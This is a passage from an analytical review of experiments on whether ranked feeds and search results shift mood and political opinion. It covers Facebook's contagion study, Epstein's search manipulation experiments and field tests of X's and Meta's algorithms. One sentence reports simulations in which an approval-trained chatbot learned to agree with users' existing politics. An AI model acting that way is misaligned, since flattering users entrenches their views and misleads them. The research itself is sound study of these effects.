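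Other studies found much the same. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) compared word counts with reported emotions for 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users. The correlations were between 0.1 and 0.2, so the word counts accounted for only 1% to 4% of the variation in reported emotions. *The Psychologist* describes a study of recorded everyday speech in which emotional words had no association with the speakers' reported mood, so the problem may not be limited to social media.

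A poor measure of individuals can still detect a shift in the average of 155,000 people if its errors are random, because they then cancel out. *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into…* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that they are. Across four studies of young adults, the use of emotion words on Facebook neither predicted nor followed from how people said they felt. When Kross and colleagues simulated much larger samples, significant relationships appeared, but in three of six models they ran in the wrong direction, so a larger sample would only have made a wrong answer look more certain. Human judges who read the same posts consistently predicted the writers' feelings, so the posts contained information that the word counts missed.

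### Catching a mood or copying a tone

People might also match the tone of their feed without feeling any different. Someone whose friends are all complaining may think it tactless to announce a promotion, or may just pick up their vocabulary. Kramer and colleagues accept that mimicry may explain part of their results but argue that it can't explain all of them. If people only copied, hiding negative posts should reduce negative words and leave positive words unchanged, but positive words rose. That result is the least secure of the four because its P value is misprinted. The rise in negative words when positive posts were hidden is better evidence for the same argument.

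Panger answers that cutting posts with one emotion also raises the other emotion's share of the feed. Suppose a feed has 100 posts, of which 47 are positive, 22 are negative and none are both. If the filter hides half the positive posts, all 22 negative ones remain. The matching control group loses the same number of posts at random and sees only about 17 negative ones. People with the filtered feed could therefore write more negative words simply by copying what they saw.

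That calculation depends on how many posts contain both positive and negative words. In the notes to a separate journal critique, Panger acknowledges that hiding positive posts would lower the share of negative ones if the overlap were large enough. The threshold is an overlap of about 10.5% of all posts, which is what one would expect if positive and negative words occurred independently. Long posts are more likely to contain both, so the real figure could well be higher. In that case, people wrote more negative words despite seeing fewer negative posts than their controls, which simple copying would not explain. Panger assumes a low overlap partly because participants wrote more words expressing the emotion opposite to the one hidden, but that inference assumes they were matching the emotion in their feeds. Kramer told Panger by email in 2015 that he did not know the overlap.

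Conformity could still explain the results. Someone who sees fewer cheerful posts might feel freer to complain, and their posts would look the same as if they had caught a bad mood. Kramer and colleagues also considered whether people were reacting to their friends' news rather than their emotions. They reasoned that bad news should then have had a stronger effect than good news, but found no difference. This makes reactions to news a less likely explanation, but has no bearing on conformity.

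### Rain in another city

Three months before the experiment appeared, another group that included Kramer had published much larger estimates of contagion. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain as a natural experiment, because rain affects what people post but isn't affected by it. If people in a dry city post gloomier things when it rains on their friends elsewhere, the friends' posts are a plausible cause.

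Coviello and colleagues used 1,180 days of posts by English-speaking users in the 100 largest US cities, from January 2009 to March 2012. A rainy day reduced the number of positive posts by 1.19% and increased negative ones by 1.16%. They then estimated how these changes affected posts by friends in cities where it was not raining. Each extra positive post led to 1.75 more positive posts among the writer's friends, and each extra negative post to 1.29 more negative ones. Posts of each kind also reduced friends' posts of the other kind. By their estimate, a rainy day in New York produced about 1,500 extra negative posts there and 700 among friends in other cities.

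As a check, the researchers tested whether tomorrow's weather affected today's posts. It should not, and they found no effect. They also adjusted for how often people mentioned the weather. The estimates stayed about the same, so friends were not simply joining in a conversation about rain.

The two Facebook studies are nevertheless very hard to reconcile. In the rainfall model, the same coefficient describes how someone responds to the average of all their friends. When the share of friends' posts that are positive falls by one percentage point, the person's own share falls by 1.75 points. Hiding half the positive posts in a feed lowers the feed's positive share from about 47% to 31%, so the model would predict a fall of roughly 28 points in the share of a participant's own posts that are positive. In the experiment, the number of positive words per thousand fell by about one, from a little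 over 50. The difference in units between posts and words can't account for a gap of this size.

One explanation is that rain affects distant friends by routes other than the feed. People also phone and text each other, and a storm in one city can delay flights or postpone a match that matters to people in another. Removing talk about the weather would not remove those effects. The experiment changed only the feed, so its much smaller figures are a better guide to the feed's effect. However, both studies used LIWC, so the rainfall study provides no independent evidence that anyone's feelings changed.

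### Asking people how they feel

Panger used a simpler way to learn about mood, asking participants to report their emotions while they browsed Facebook or Twitter. They were mostly winding down, and their emotions leaned slightly negative. The emotions most overrepresented in posts tended not to be the ones people felt while reading. This offers little support for contagion, but people choose when to browse, and they may open the app because they are already tired.

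Deactivation experiments remove that choice by paying a random group to stay away. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest, which ran before the 2020 US election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for the first week only. Afterwards everyone answered three questions about how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

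Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Averaged over the questions and platforms, the effect was equivalent to 3.8% of people moving one step up a five-step scale, for instance from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The Instagram result did not meet the study's threshold for significance once Allcott and colleagues adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. For comparison, psychological treatments such as mindfulness training improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average. Seven earlier and much smaller deactivation experiments had a weighted average effect of 0.11 standard deviations.

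These results count against a reassuring conclusion that Facebook drew from its experiment. Kramer and colleagues thought they had evidence against the theory that friends' happy posts make people feel worse by comparison. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, wrote in 2014 that its research indicated people respond positively to positive posts. In the experiment, positive posts outnumbered negative ones two to one. If contagion were the main way Facebook affected mood, and the feed of 2020 had a similar balance, people who gave up Facebook should have become slightly less happy, but they became slightly happier.

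But deactivation removes arguments, advertisements and notifications as well as emotional posts. According to phone records, participants spent about three-quarters of the time they saved by deactivating Facebook on other apps, and all of the time they saved by deactivating Instagram. The experiment therefore compares Facebook with a mixture of YouTube, TikTok, web browsing and so on, and can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of the whole product. Also, fewer than 1% of the people invited took part.

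Participants in such studies also know what they have given up, and people who believe that social media is bad for them may report feeling better once they stop. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has used this argument against its own research. Reuters' *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reports that Meta's scientists ran a deactivation study in 2020 under the name Project Mercury. According to internal documents quoted by Carrier Management (2025), a week without Facebook left participants with "lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison". The filings, from a lawsuit by US school districts, allege that Meta then stopped the work and blamed the results on the "existing media narrative", although one employee insisted that they were valid. According to Fast Company, Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the study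 had failed to overcome expectation effects.

The objection has some force against a study that compares people who quit with people who carry on. Allcott and colleagues reduced the problem by having the control group also quit for a week, so everyone experienced deactivating, but they say they can't rule the problem out.

*Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments with more than 870 participants in total. Asking some of them to keep their social media use under 30 or 60 minutes a day did not improve their mental health. Most of those asked to cut back went over their limit, so the result is better evidence about the effect of asking people to cut back than about the effect of using social media less.

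The 2012 experiment changed only the content of people's feeds, but its measure of mood was poor. In the deactivation studies, participants reported their own mood but gave up the entire service, so the effect of the feed could not be isolated. Researchers have since tried to measure the effect of ranking by reordering people's feeds and asking how they feel.

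## Experiments with biased search rankings

A mock search engine can isolate the effect of ranking better than a deactivation study, because researchers can give everyone the same web pages and change only their order. Robert Epstein, a psychologist at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, tried this with undecided voters in early 2013. He recalls in *The Ultimate Mind Control Machine* (2024) that he expected biased results to shift voting preferences by 2 or 3 percent, but that the shift was 43 percent. He and his colleague Ronald Robertson named the effect the search engine manipulation effect (SEME).

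The researchers chose the manipulation themselves, as in the Facebook study, so the results show how far a ranking can sway people but not whether optimising for engagement rewards swaying them.

### The same pages in a different order

Epstein and Robertson (2015) reported five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*. The first three each used 102 people from the San Diego area, who chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister of Australia in 2010. On average, participants rated their familiarity with the candidates at 1.4 out of 10. They read short biographies, said how they would vote, spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine called Kadoodle, and then said again how they would vote.

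Kadoodle offered 30 real search results, six to a page, and independent raters had scored how far each linked article favoured one candidate. One group saw the most pro-Gillard articles first and the most pro-Abbott ones last. A second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Participants could open all 30, but they spent most of their time on the first page and clicked mainly on the top results, so the groups read quite different articles. Epstein and Robertson cite an analysis of about 300 million clicks that found the same pattern among real searchers, with 91.5% of clicks going to the first page and 32.5% to the first result.

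The main measure is vote manipulation power (VMP), the percentage increase in the number of participants favouring the promoted candidate. If x people favour that candidate before searching and x′ afterwards, VMP = (x′ − x)/x. Suppose 100 people see results that promote a candidate, and her supporters rise from 40 to 55. VMP is 15/40, or 37.5%, although the net change is only 15 people in 100. If she had started with 60 supporters, the same gain of 15 would give a VMP of 25%.

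Epstein and Robertson combine the biased groups before calculating VMP. In the first experiment, Gillard's supporters in the group that saw her promoted rose from 8 to 22, out of 34 people. Abbott's supporters in the group that saw him promoted rose from 23 to 24. The total rose from 31 to 46, which gives a VMP of 48.4%, but 14 of the 15 added supporters came from Gillard's group. The table gives VMP for all five experiments beside the net gain as a share of everyone who saw a biased ranking, calculated from the printed vote counts.

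| Experiment | Participants | VMP | Net gain, share of people shown a bias | Showed no awareness of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no mask | 102 | 48.4% | 22.1% | 75% |
| San Diego, mild mask | 102 | 63.3% | 27.9% | 85% |
| San Diego, stronger mask | 102 | 36.7% | 16.2% | 100% |
| United States, online | 2,100 | 37.1% | 18.6% | 91.4% |
| India, 2014 election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6% | 99.5% |

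The masks hid the bias by placing an opposing article near the top. In the mild version, the fourth result was swapped with the 27th, so five of the six results on the first page still favoured the same candidate. In the stronger version, the third was swapped with the 28th. Fewer people then seemed to notice anything. Epstein and Robertson asked participants whether anything about the rankings had bothered them, and counted those whose comments mentioned bias. They didn't ask about bias directly for fear of suggesting it. Someone who noticed the bias but didn't mind it would therefore count as unaware, and they accept that they probably missed some people.

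Each group in the San Diego experiments had 34 people, so the figures are rough and their confidence intervals overlap. In the third experiment, the groups' votes did not differ significantly after the search, but the rise in VMP was significant.

The online experiment is much better evidence. It used the stronger mask and 700 people per group, recruited from all 50 states through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Before searching, between 45% and 48% of each group preferred Gillard. Afterwards, 70% of the group that saw her promoted preferred her, compared with 54% of the control group and 33% of the group that saw Abbott promoted. Because Epstein and Robertson assigned people to groups at random, these results can be compared directly, without a special measure. A few minutes with a biased ranking greatly changed how people said they would vote in a contest they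 knew nothing about.

### Voters who knew the candidates

Epstein and Robertson recognised that real voters know the candidates and hear about them every day, either of which might weaken the effect. The online experiment gave some support for this, as VMP was 19.3% among participants who said they were fairly familiar with the candidates and 38.7% among the rest.

They ran the fifth experiment with undecided English-speaking voters during India's 2014 national election. Each participant saw search results that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. Participants rated their familiarity with the three at between 7.7 and 8.5 out of 10. VMP fell to 10.6%. Gandhi gained 29 supporters among the 709 people who saw him promoted, Kejriwal gained 16 among 688, and Modi gained 32 among 753.

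The experiment had no group with a neutral order, so it didn't measure how many people would have changed their minds after reading a balanced set of results. But its groups can be compared with one another. Modi's support rose by 4 percentage points among people who saw him promoted and fell by about 2 points among those who saw a rival promoted. The ranking therefore shifted support by a few points, compared with about 20 in the Australian contest.

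The paper's abstract nevertheless says that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences "by 20% or more". *Watching the watchers*, an analysis by Zweig published by the research group AlgorithmWatch, traces the 20% to a recalculation of the Indian data. Across the three groups, 133 people switched to the promoted candidate and 56 switched away from him. Epstein and Robertson removed those 56 from the sample, which raised VMP from 10.6% to 19.8%. They reason that a search engine could learn which voters react against biased results and not show them any. But the experiment identified these people only by how they had already reacted, and removing them means counting the voters the candidate gained without subtracting those he lost.

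Epstein has also often cited a figure of 80% "in some demographic groups", which comes from moderate Republicans in the online experiment. The printed confidence interval, 62.5% to 97.5%, is what the standard formula gives for 20 initial supporters. The equivalent figure from India, 72.7% among unemployed men in Kerala, is consistent with 11. Zweig objects that researchers who look at enough small groups will find a very large effect in one of them by chance.

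### Warnings and alternating results

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the online experiment with 3,600 people in 39 countries, though 86% of them were in the United States. The candidates were David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the rivals in Britain's 2015 election, and the researchers collected the data in the days before the vote. Among the 1,200 people who saw no warning, the VMP was 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in the earlier experiment.

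Another 1,200 saw a banner above the results, with a caution symbol and a message that the ranking favoured a named candidate. Their VMP was 22.1%. The remaining 1,200 saw the banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate it favoured, and their VMP was 13.8%. The banner alone cut the effect by 43%, and the banner with labels cut it by 65%.

The labels changed what people read. In the biased orders, the first 15 results favoured one candidate and the last 15 the other. Participants with labels could see the change at the 16th result, and they clicked on that result and read it much more than other participants did. More of them also moved away from the promoted candidate, which Epstein and colleagues interpret as resistance to an attempt at persuasion. Embarrassment could also have contributed, because someone who has just read that the results lean towards Cameron may not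 want to report a sudden preference for him, whatever they privately think.

Without a warning, 8.1% of participants seemed to notice the bias, and it influenced them more than it influenced the rest. Their VMP was 67.9%, against 36.8% for those who showed no awareness. Epstein and Robertson had found a similar pattern in 2015, and suggested that people trust search rankings so much that they take a visible slant as confirmation that the favored candidate is better. But participants were not randomly assigned to notice the bias, and those who did may have read more of the one-sided articles, which would both reveal the slant and increase its effect. Among people who saw only the banner, the pattern reversed, and VMP was 16.7% for those who showed awareness and 23.6% for the rest.

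Epstein and colleagues report that only alternating the results, one for Cameron and then one for Miliband, eliminated the effect completely. The control group in each experiment saw this order, so neither candidate was promoted and there were no gains from promotion to reduce. They instead used the change in Miliband's vote, which was smaller than any of the effects in the biased groups. They suggest an equal-time rule for election searches. Such a rule needs a question with clear sides and someone to decide which side each page is on. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, accept that the rule would make ordinary search results worthless, since people use a search engine to find the best pages first.

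### Debated topics, replications and null results

Epstein and Li applied the method to questions other than elections, with 1,137 US residents who said they had no strong beliefs on the topic. The number of people choosing the promoted side rose by 25.0% on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, by 30.9% on fracking and by 17.8% on whether people are born gay or choose to be. On artificial intelligence, that was a net gain of 31 people out of 246. This time they used no mask, and between 29% and 50% of participants noticed the bias. They collected the data in March 2016, eight years before publication.

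Epstein and Li write that other work has partially or fully replicated SEME many times, and cite 15 publications. Epstein was an author of eight of them, including one about people's willingness to disclose personal information. Another of the 15, *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021), found no effect of ranking. It acknowledges, however, that several earlier studies had found shifts towards the favoured viewpoint, on medical treatments and vaccination as well as elections, so the evidence for the effect does not come only from Epstein's laboratory.

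Draws and colleagues wanted to know why SEME happens. A biased ranking might work through *order*, if people give more weight to the results they read first or the ones that rank highest. Or it might work through *exposure*, if people adopt the most common view among the pages they look at. Epstein's experiments can't separate the two, because nearly every result on the first page favoured the same side, so someone who read only that page saw mostly one view.

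Draws and colleagues therefore put all their results on one page, five in favour and five against, and varied only the order. In the most extreme version, all the results for one side came above those for the other. The 364 participants had mild opinions on one of five questions, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Their attitudes changed by about one point on a seven-point scale, whatever the order. A Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis that order made no difference, by a factor of 8.6. An exploratory analysis suggested that people tended to adopt the majority view among the results they had examined.

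This null result is weaker than it looks, because the study measured how far participants moved but not in which direction. Suppose that after a mildly biased page, half the participants move one point towards the side ranked at the top and half move one point away. After an extremely biased page, everyone moves one point towards it. The average size of the change is one point in both cases, so the analysis would find no difference between a ranking with no net effect and one that persuaded everybody. Draws and colleagues used the size of the change because half the pages favoured each side, so the raw scores might have cancelled out. Measuring movement towards the favoured side would have avoided both problems.

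Even so, exposure is a plausible explanation for much of SEME. Participants in this experiment clicked on only two or three links, but they could read the titles and summaries of all ten results at once. Their clicks also spread further down the page than usual. In Epstein's set-up, most of the opposing results were two or more clicks away. If exposure is the cause, a search engine could prevent much of the effect by including both sides on the first page, and would not have to alternate them exactly.

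People with firm opinions are harder to persuade. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) studied 203 people who felt strongly about atheism, intellectual property or school uniforms. Some saw a balanced page of results, and others saw one biased against their view. The study found no evidence of systematic opinion change, though labels showing each result's stance led people to click on a wider range of views. In *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024), participants with strong opinions read more opposing content when the ranking was biased, but they interacted less with the page overall, and 19% gave up the search. The paper suggests that the results provoked a backlash, though some people may just have lost interest. Either way, a search engine that depends on people using it has a reason not to show them rankings biased against their convictions.

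Epstein and Robertson speculated that hundreds of exposures over an election campaign would make the shifts both stable and larger. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a 2025 paper in Epstein's series, tested successive searches with the same bias. VMP rose from 14.3% after the first search to 20.2% after the second and 22.6% after the third, so the effect accumulated, but the third search added less than the second. Wang and Liu (2024), in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, gave 1,321 people three searches each on debated topics and also found that most of the change in attitudes came with the first. The effect seems to level off rather than keep growing. However, three searches are a poor guide to a campaign of several months, and Epstein concedes in both his 2015 and 2024 papers that the shifts may be short-lived.

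### When the search engine gives an answer

People still choose what to read from a ranked list. But many search pages now begin with a direct answer, and people satisfied with it may read nothing else.

*Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) tested 182 people who had mild views on obesity, school uniforms or intellectual property. They saw a results page topped by a featured snippet, a highlighted passage that answers the query. The snippet came from a web page that argued for one side, while the results below it alternated between the two sides. A similar arrangement had suppressed the search engine manipulation effect (SEME), yet attitudes still followed the snippet. On a seven-point scale, people moved 0.55 points in favour when the snippet was in favour and 0.28 points against when it was against. Only 18% clicked on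 any result.

The snippet also influenced the reasons people gave. Bink and colleagues sorted arguments into seven kinds, such as moral, economic or practical. Of 99 people who had not already used the snippet's kind of argument, 32 used it afterwards. Bink and colleagues compare this with the one in seven expected by chance, but that baseline assumes people are equally likely to think of all seven kinds, which is unlikely. Participants' comments suggest that they thought about what they read. Some said the snippet had raised a point they had never considered, and others questioned its source. People can adopt a good argument without being manipulated, and the experiment doesn't show how many would have been equally persuaded by the best argument on the other side.

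*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), by Epstein and others, added answer boxes to the biased rankings of the earlier experiments. In the first experiment, VMP was 44.1% without a box and 48.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw a box clicked on fewer results, 3.35 on average compared with 4.25. Without a box, the biased ranking in this experiment worked mainly by turning people against the rival candidate, whose rating for overall impression fell from 7.1 to 4.4 out of 10, while the promoted candidate's slipped from 7.1 to 6.9.

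The same paper reports that a single question and answer on a simulated voice assistant shifted preferences by more than 40%. The listener hears one answer instead of a ranked list, so there are no lower results to consider. The participants were again choosing a prime minister of Australia, and this answer was a large part of what they knew about the candidates.

These experiments are relevant to AI-written answers, which appear in the same prominent position, but they are an imperfect guide to the size of the effect. A featured snippet quotes one page, whereas a language model can combine several, state both sides or leave one out, and a chatbot can also respond to a person's objections. A chatbot trained on users' approval may not push a single viewpoint. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, such a chatbot learned to agree with whatever politics the user already had. That could entrench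 existing opinions, which would not show up in VMP because it counts only people who switch sides.

### From a mock search engine to an election

Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that a biased search engine could overturn in a two-candidate race as

W = i × u × VMP,

where i is the share of voters with Internet access and u is the share of those who are undecided. In their example, 80% of voters are online, 10% of these are undecided and VMP is 25%, so W is 2%.

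Zweig objects that VMP adds together the effects of promoting each candidate, while a real search engine could promote only one. The objection is right about what VMP means, but the formula still holds. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 voters are online and undecided, with 40 leaning each way. A VMP of 25% brings the promoted candidate 10 more supporters, all from the rival. Each switch counts twice in the margin, because one candidate gains a vote and the other loses one, so the margin changes by 20 votes, or 2%, as the formula predicts. But only 10 of the 80 undecided voters changed sides, which is 12.5% rather than 25%.

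Epstein and Robertson themselves describe VMP as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed, but in a two-candidate race it is roughly twice that proportion. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, another 2025 paper in the series, repeats the mistake when it sums up the original study as evidence that biased results can shift between 20% and 80% of undecided voters. With three candidates, VMP is even harder to interpret. Zweig constructs a case in which it reaches 110%. Zweig also calculates that the Indian experiment moved between 2% and 4% of all participants, depending on the candidate, which is close to what Epstein had originally expected to find.

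The predicted margin depends heavily on which VMP goes into the formula. With 80% of voters online and 10% of them undecided, the 37.1% from the Australian contest gives a margin of 3.0%. The 10.6% from India gives 0.8%, and Epstein and Robertson say that a third candidate can reduce the margin by up to a quarter. They suggest that a company might increase it by adjusting its rankings continually and sending them only to persuadable voters, but no experiment has tested such targeting on real voters. Their estimate that a VMP of 20% should be easy to reach relies on the Indian figures from which they had removed people who reacted against the bias.

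The 2015 paper notes that nearly a quarter of national elections are won by less than 3%, and says that SEME "could conceivably" affect a substantial number. Epstein (2016) made a much stronger claim a year later in *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections*, writing that Google "has already been determining" the outcomes of more than 25% of the world's national elections. A later version in ProMarket says "has likely been determining".

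A narrow margin shows only that a small push could have changed the result. To have decided an election, Google's results must have favoured the eventual winner by enough to account for the whole margin. Epstein and Robertson suggest that this could happen without anyone intending it, because popular candidates attract more links and clicks, rise in the rankings and so become more popular. But a ranking that follows popularity would usually help the candidate who is already ahead, so it would rarely change the winner.

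Epstein has tried to collect direct evidence by recording what real people see. *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes software that had saved over 66 million search results, suggestions and other short-lived items from the computers of more than 13,000 registered voters. He testified that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016 and, without monitoring, could shift between 6.4 million and 25.5 million in 2024. He also said that Google turned off political bias in its search results during one election, on the day that three senators wrote to its chief executive.

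Recording search results makes sense because they vary between people and leave no public trace. But the recordings don't show how people voted. In the testimony, the experiments are the evidence that rankings can shift votes, and the monitoring is the evidence that companies use this power. Estimating the number of votes shifted therefore means extrapolating from the laboratory to the electorate. If the true effect is nearer to the Indian figure than the Australian one, the estimate would be several times smaller. An imbalance in the recordings would not establish intent either. Epstein and Li write that any useful search algorithm will nearly always favour one perspective, whether because of the programmers, company policy or what is most common on the web.

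Google has denied favouring candidates, though its denial is hard to check. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a company spokesperson told *Wired* that Google has an interest in delivering only unbiased results because its reputation depends on trust. *Researchers claim that Google could 'rig the 2016 election'* (Addady, 2015), an article in *Fortune*, presented the five experiments as a finding about the coming presidential race, although none of them had involved an American candidate.

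Independent studies of real search pages do find bias, but of a less partisan kind. Summarising this research, Bink and colleagues write that results on debated topics often lean towards one viewpoint, and that search engines tend to return pages that affirm the wording of the query and to promote what is already popular. If someone who searches for the benefits of a policy gets mostly favourable pages, part of the bias comes from the query. Epstein's participants could not introduce or correct for this kind of bias. In the 2017 experiment, for instance, the query was fixed. The 2017 paper also cites an audit that found election-related bias in the ranking of Twitter's search results. The paper suggests that this bias could have had a large effect on users, but the audit did not measure that effect.

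The laboratory differs from an election in other ways. Participants had one source of information and a few minutes to use it, then answered straight away. A real voter also hears from friends, opponents' campaigns and the news, and may have weeks to forget a search. Epstein and Robertson reply that voters would see biased results repeatedly, and that rivals can answer an advertisement but not a ranking controlled by one dominant company. A rival can't reorder Google's results, but it can still reach the same voters through other channels. The effect was much smaller in India, where a campaign was well under way, which is consistent with those channels making a difference.

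None of these experiments tested whether a search engine gains anything by changing its users' opinions. Epstein and colleagues recorded clicks to see what people read, but did not check whether those who changed their minds went on to search or click more. In the popularity loop that Epstein and Robertson describe, an algorithm that promotes popular pages could sway voters without benefiting from their new opinions. A test of the incentive would have to train the ranking on participants' behaviour over many searches and compare it with a ranking trained on people whose opinions stayed fixed.

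## Field experiments on live social media feeds

Unlike the search experiments, which used a mock website, a field experiment changes a feed that people already use and leaves the friends, news and arguments in the rest of their lives unchanged. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran one on X without the company's help. In 2023, X's users could choose between an algorithmic feed, which adds posts from accounts they don't follow and reorders the rest, and a chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow, newest first. The researchers paid people to stick to one or the other.

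### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The polling firm YouGov recruited US adults who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed surveys at the start and end of the study. Each person used either X's default algorithmic feed or its chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. Beforehand, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The study therefore contained two experiments, one turning the algorithm on for chronological feed users and one turning it off for algorithmic feed users.

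| Measure | Stayed chronological | Algorithm turned on | Effect of turning it on (points) | Effect of turning it off (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
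| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off are. The row on priorities seems to measure the share of each person's three chosen issues that are ones Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime, because its scores come in thirds. If so, a rise of 4.7 points is equivalent to one person in seven swapping one issue for a Republican one.

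Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index. Turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. At that size, a randomly chosen person with the algorithm would be more conservative than a randomly chosen person without it about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the feed made no difference. The algorithm did not change partisanship or affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

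The positive results come from only part of the sample, the 580 people who switched to the algorithm and the 626 who stayed on the chronological feed. The experiment that turned the algorithm off had 3,759 people, so a small sample doesn't explain why it detected no effect. Its estimate on the combined index was 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a margin of error of about 0.04 either way (calculated from the printed P value). This rules out a reversal close to 0.12 standard deviations.

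Most of the change in views was among Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample is too small to compare these groups reliably. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

### Accounts that people keep

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry has to do with whom people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. The algorithm therefore favoured conservative posts, although liberal ones remained about twice as common in this sample, which had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The feeds differed more in the types of accounts they showed. News outlets accounted for 26.7% of posts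 in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists accounted for 21.5% and 27.3%.

People who met these activists in their new feed began to follow some of them, particularly the conservative ones. Followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off stops the recommendations but leaves the accounts that people followed because of them. Consistent with this, people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm had more conservative accounts in their chronological feeds too. The difference was 9.0 percentage points, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of account people followed.

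This account is plausible, but no participant had the algorithm turned on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer that the effect lasts by comparing two groups, one that gained the algorithm and one that lost it. They also did not randomise who followed whom, so the newly followed accounts may have caused most of the change in opinion or very little of it, with the rest coming directly from seven weeks of algorithmic posts. Returning the group that gained the algorithm to the chronological feed for another seven weeks would help to settle both points.

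The two groups also differed from the start, because using the chronological feed took a deliberate choice. Its users were more likely to be graduates (63% against 56%) and to read hard news on X. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to even out such differences. But people who like to control what they see might avoid the algorithm and also react to it differently, and no survey question measured that preference.

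### Does this explain the null results at Meta?

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known earlier experiment. The researchers worked with Meta on Facebook and Instagram from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the US presidential election. They gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed in place of the usual algorithm. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Related experiments in the same project, which removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, also found no change in attitudes.

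Meta altered its algorithm while the experiment was running. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company made 63 emergency changes to the news feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues did not report them. The comparison group was therefore using a version of Facebook that did more than usual to limit misinformation. In separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during this period. According to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, Meta funded the 2023 study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, but had no right to approve it before publication.

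Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been about 22%. The real correction is probably smaller, because the fall began only on election day, nearly six weeks into the experiment, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues say that a considerable part of the reported gap may be due to the changes, which seems right. Their data are not evidence that the ordinary algorithm was worse than a chronological feed.

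The criticism matters less for the result on attitudes. For three months, the share of untrustworthy content that people saw on the chronological feed was about 70% higher than in the comparison group, but their attitudes did not detectably change. If attitudes respond so little to that kind of content, a comparison with Facebook's ordinary algorithm would probably have produced a similar result. However, the emergency changes may have affected other content that influences attitudes more, and the exact timing and effects of most of these changes are not publicly known.

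Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry they found explains Meta's null result. Guess and colleagues only turned an algorithm off, and turning X's algorithm off had no effect either. If Facebook's users had already found their pages and groups through the algorithm, they would have kept them after it was turned off. The Stanford Graduate School of Business article *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* similarly cautions that social media may have created polarisation in the past even if changing the feed no longer reduces it.

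But turning off an algorithm would also change nothing if it had never had a political effect. The X study shows how the two sets of results could both be true, but not which explanation is right for Facebook, and the platforms may well differ. X's algorithm favoured one side, while Facebook's may have had no comparable lean. Facebook users also see many posts from people they know offline, so the algorithm probably has less influence over whom they connect with. The results on affective polarisation do not conflict, since X's algorithm did not change it in either direction.

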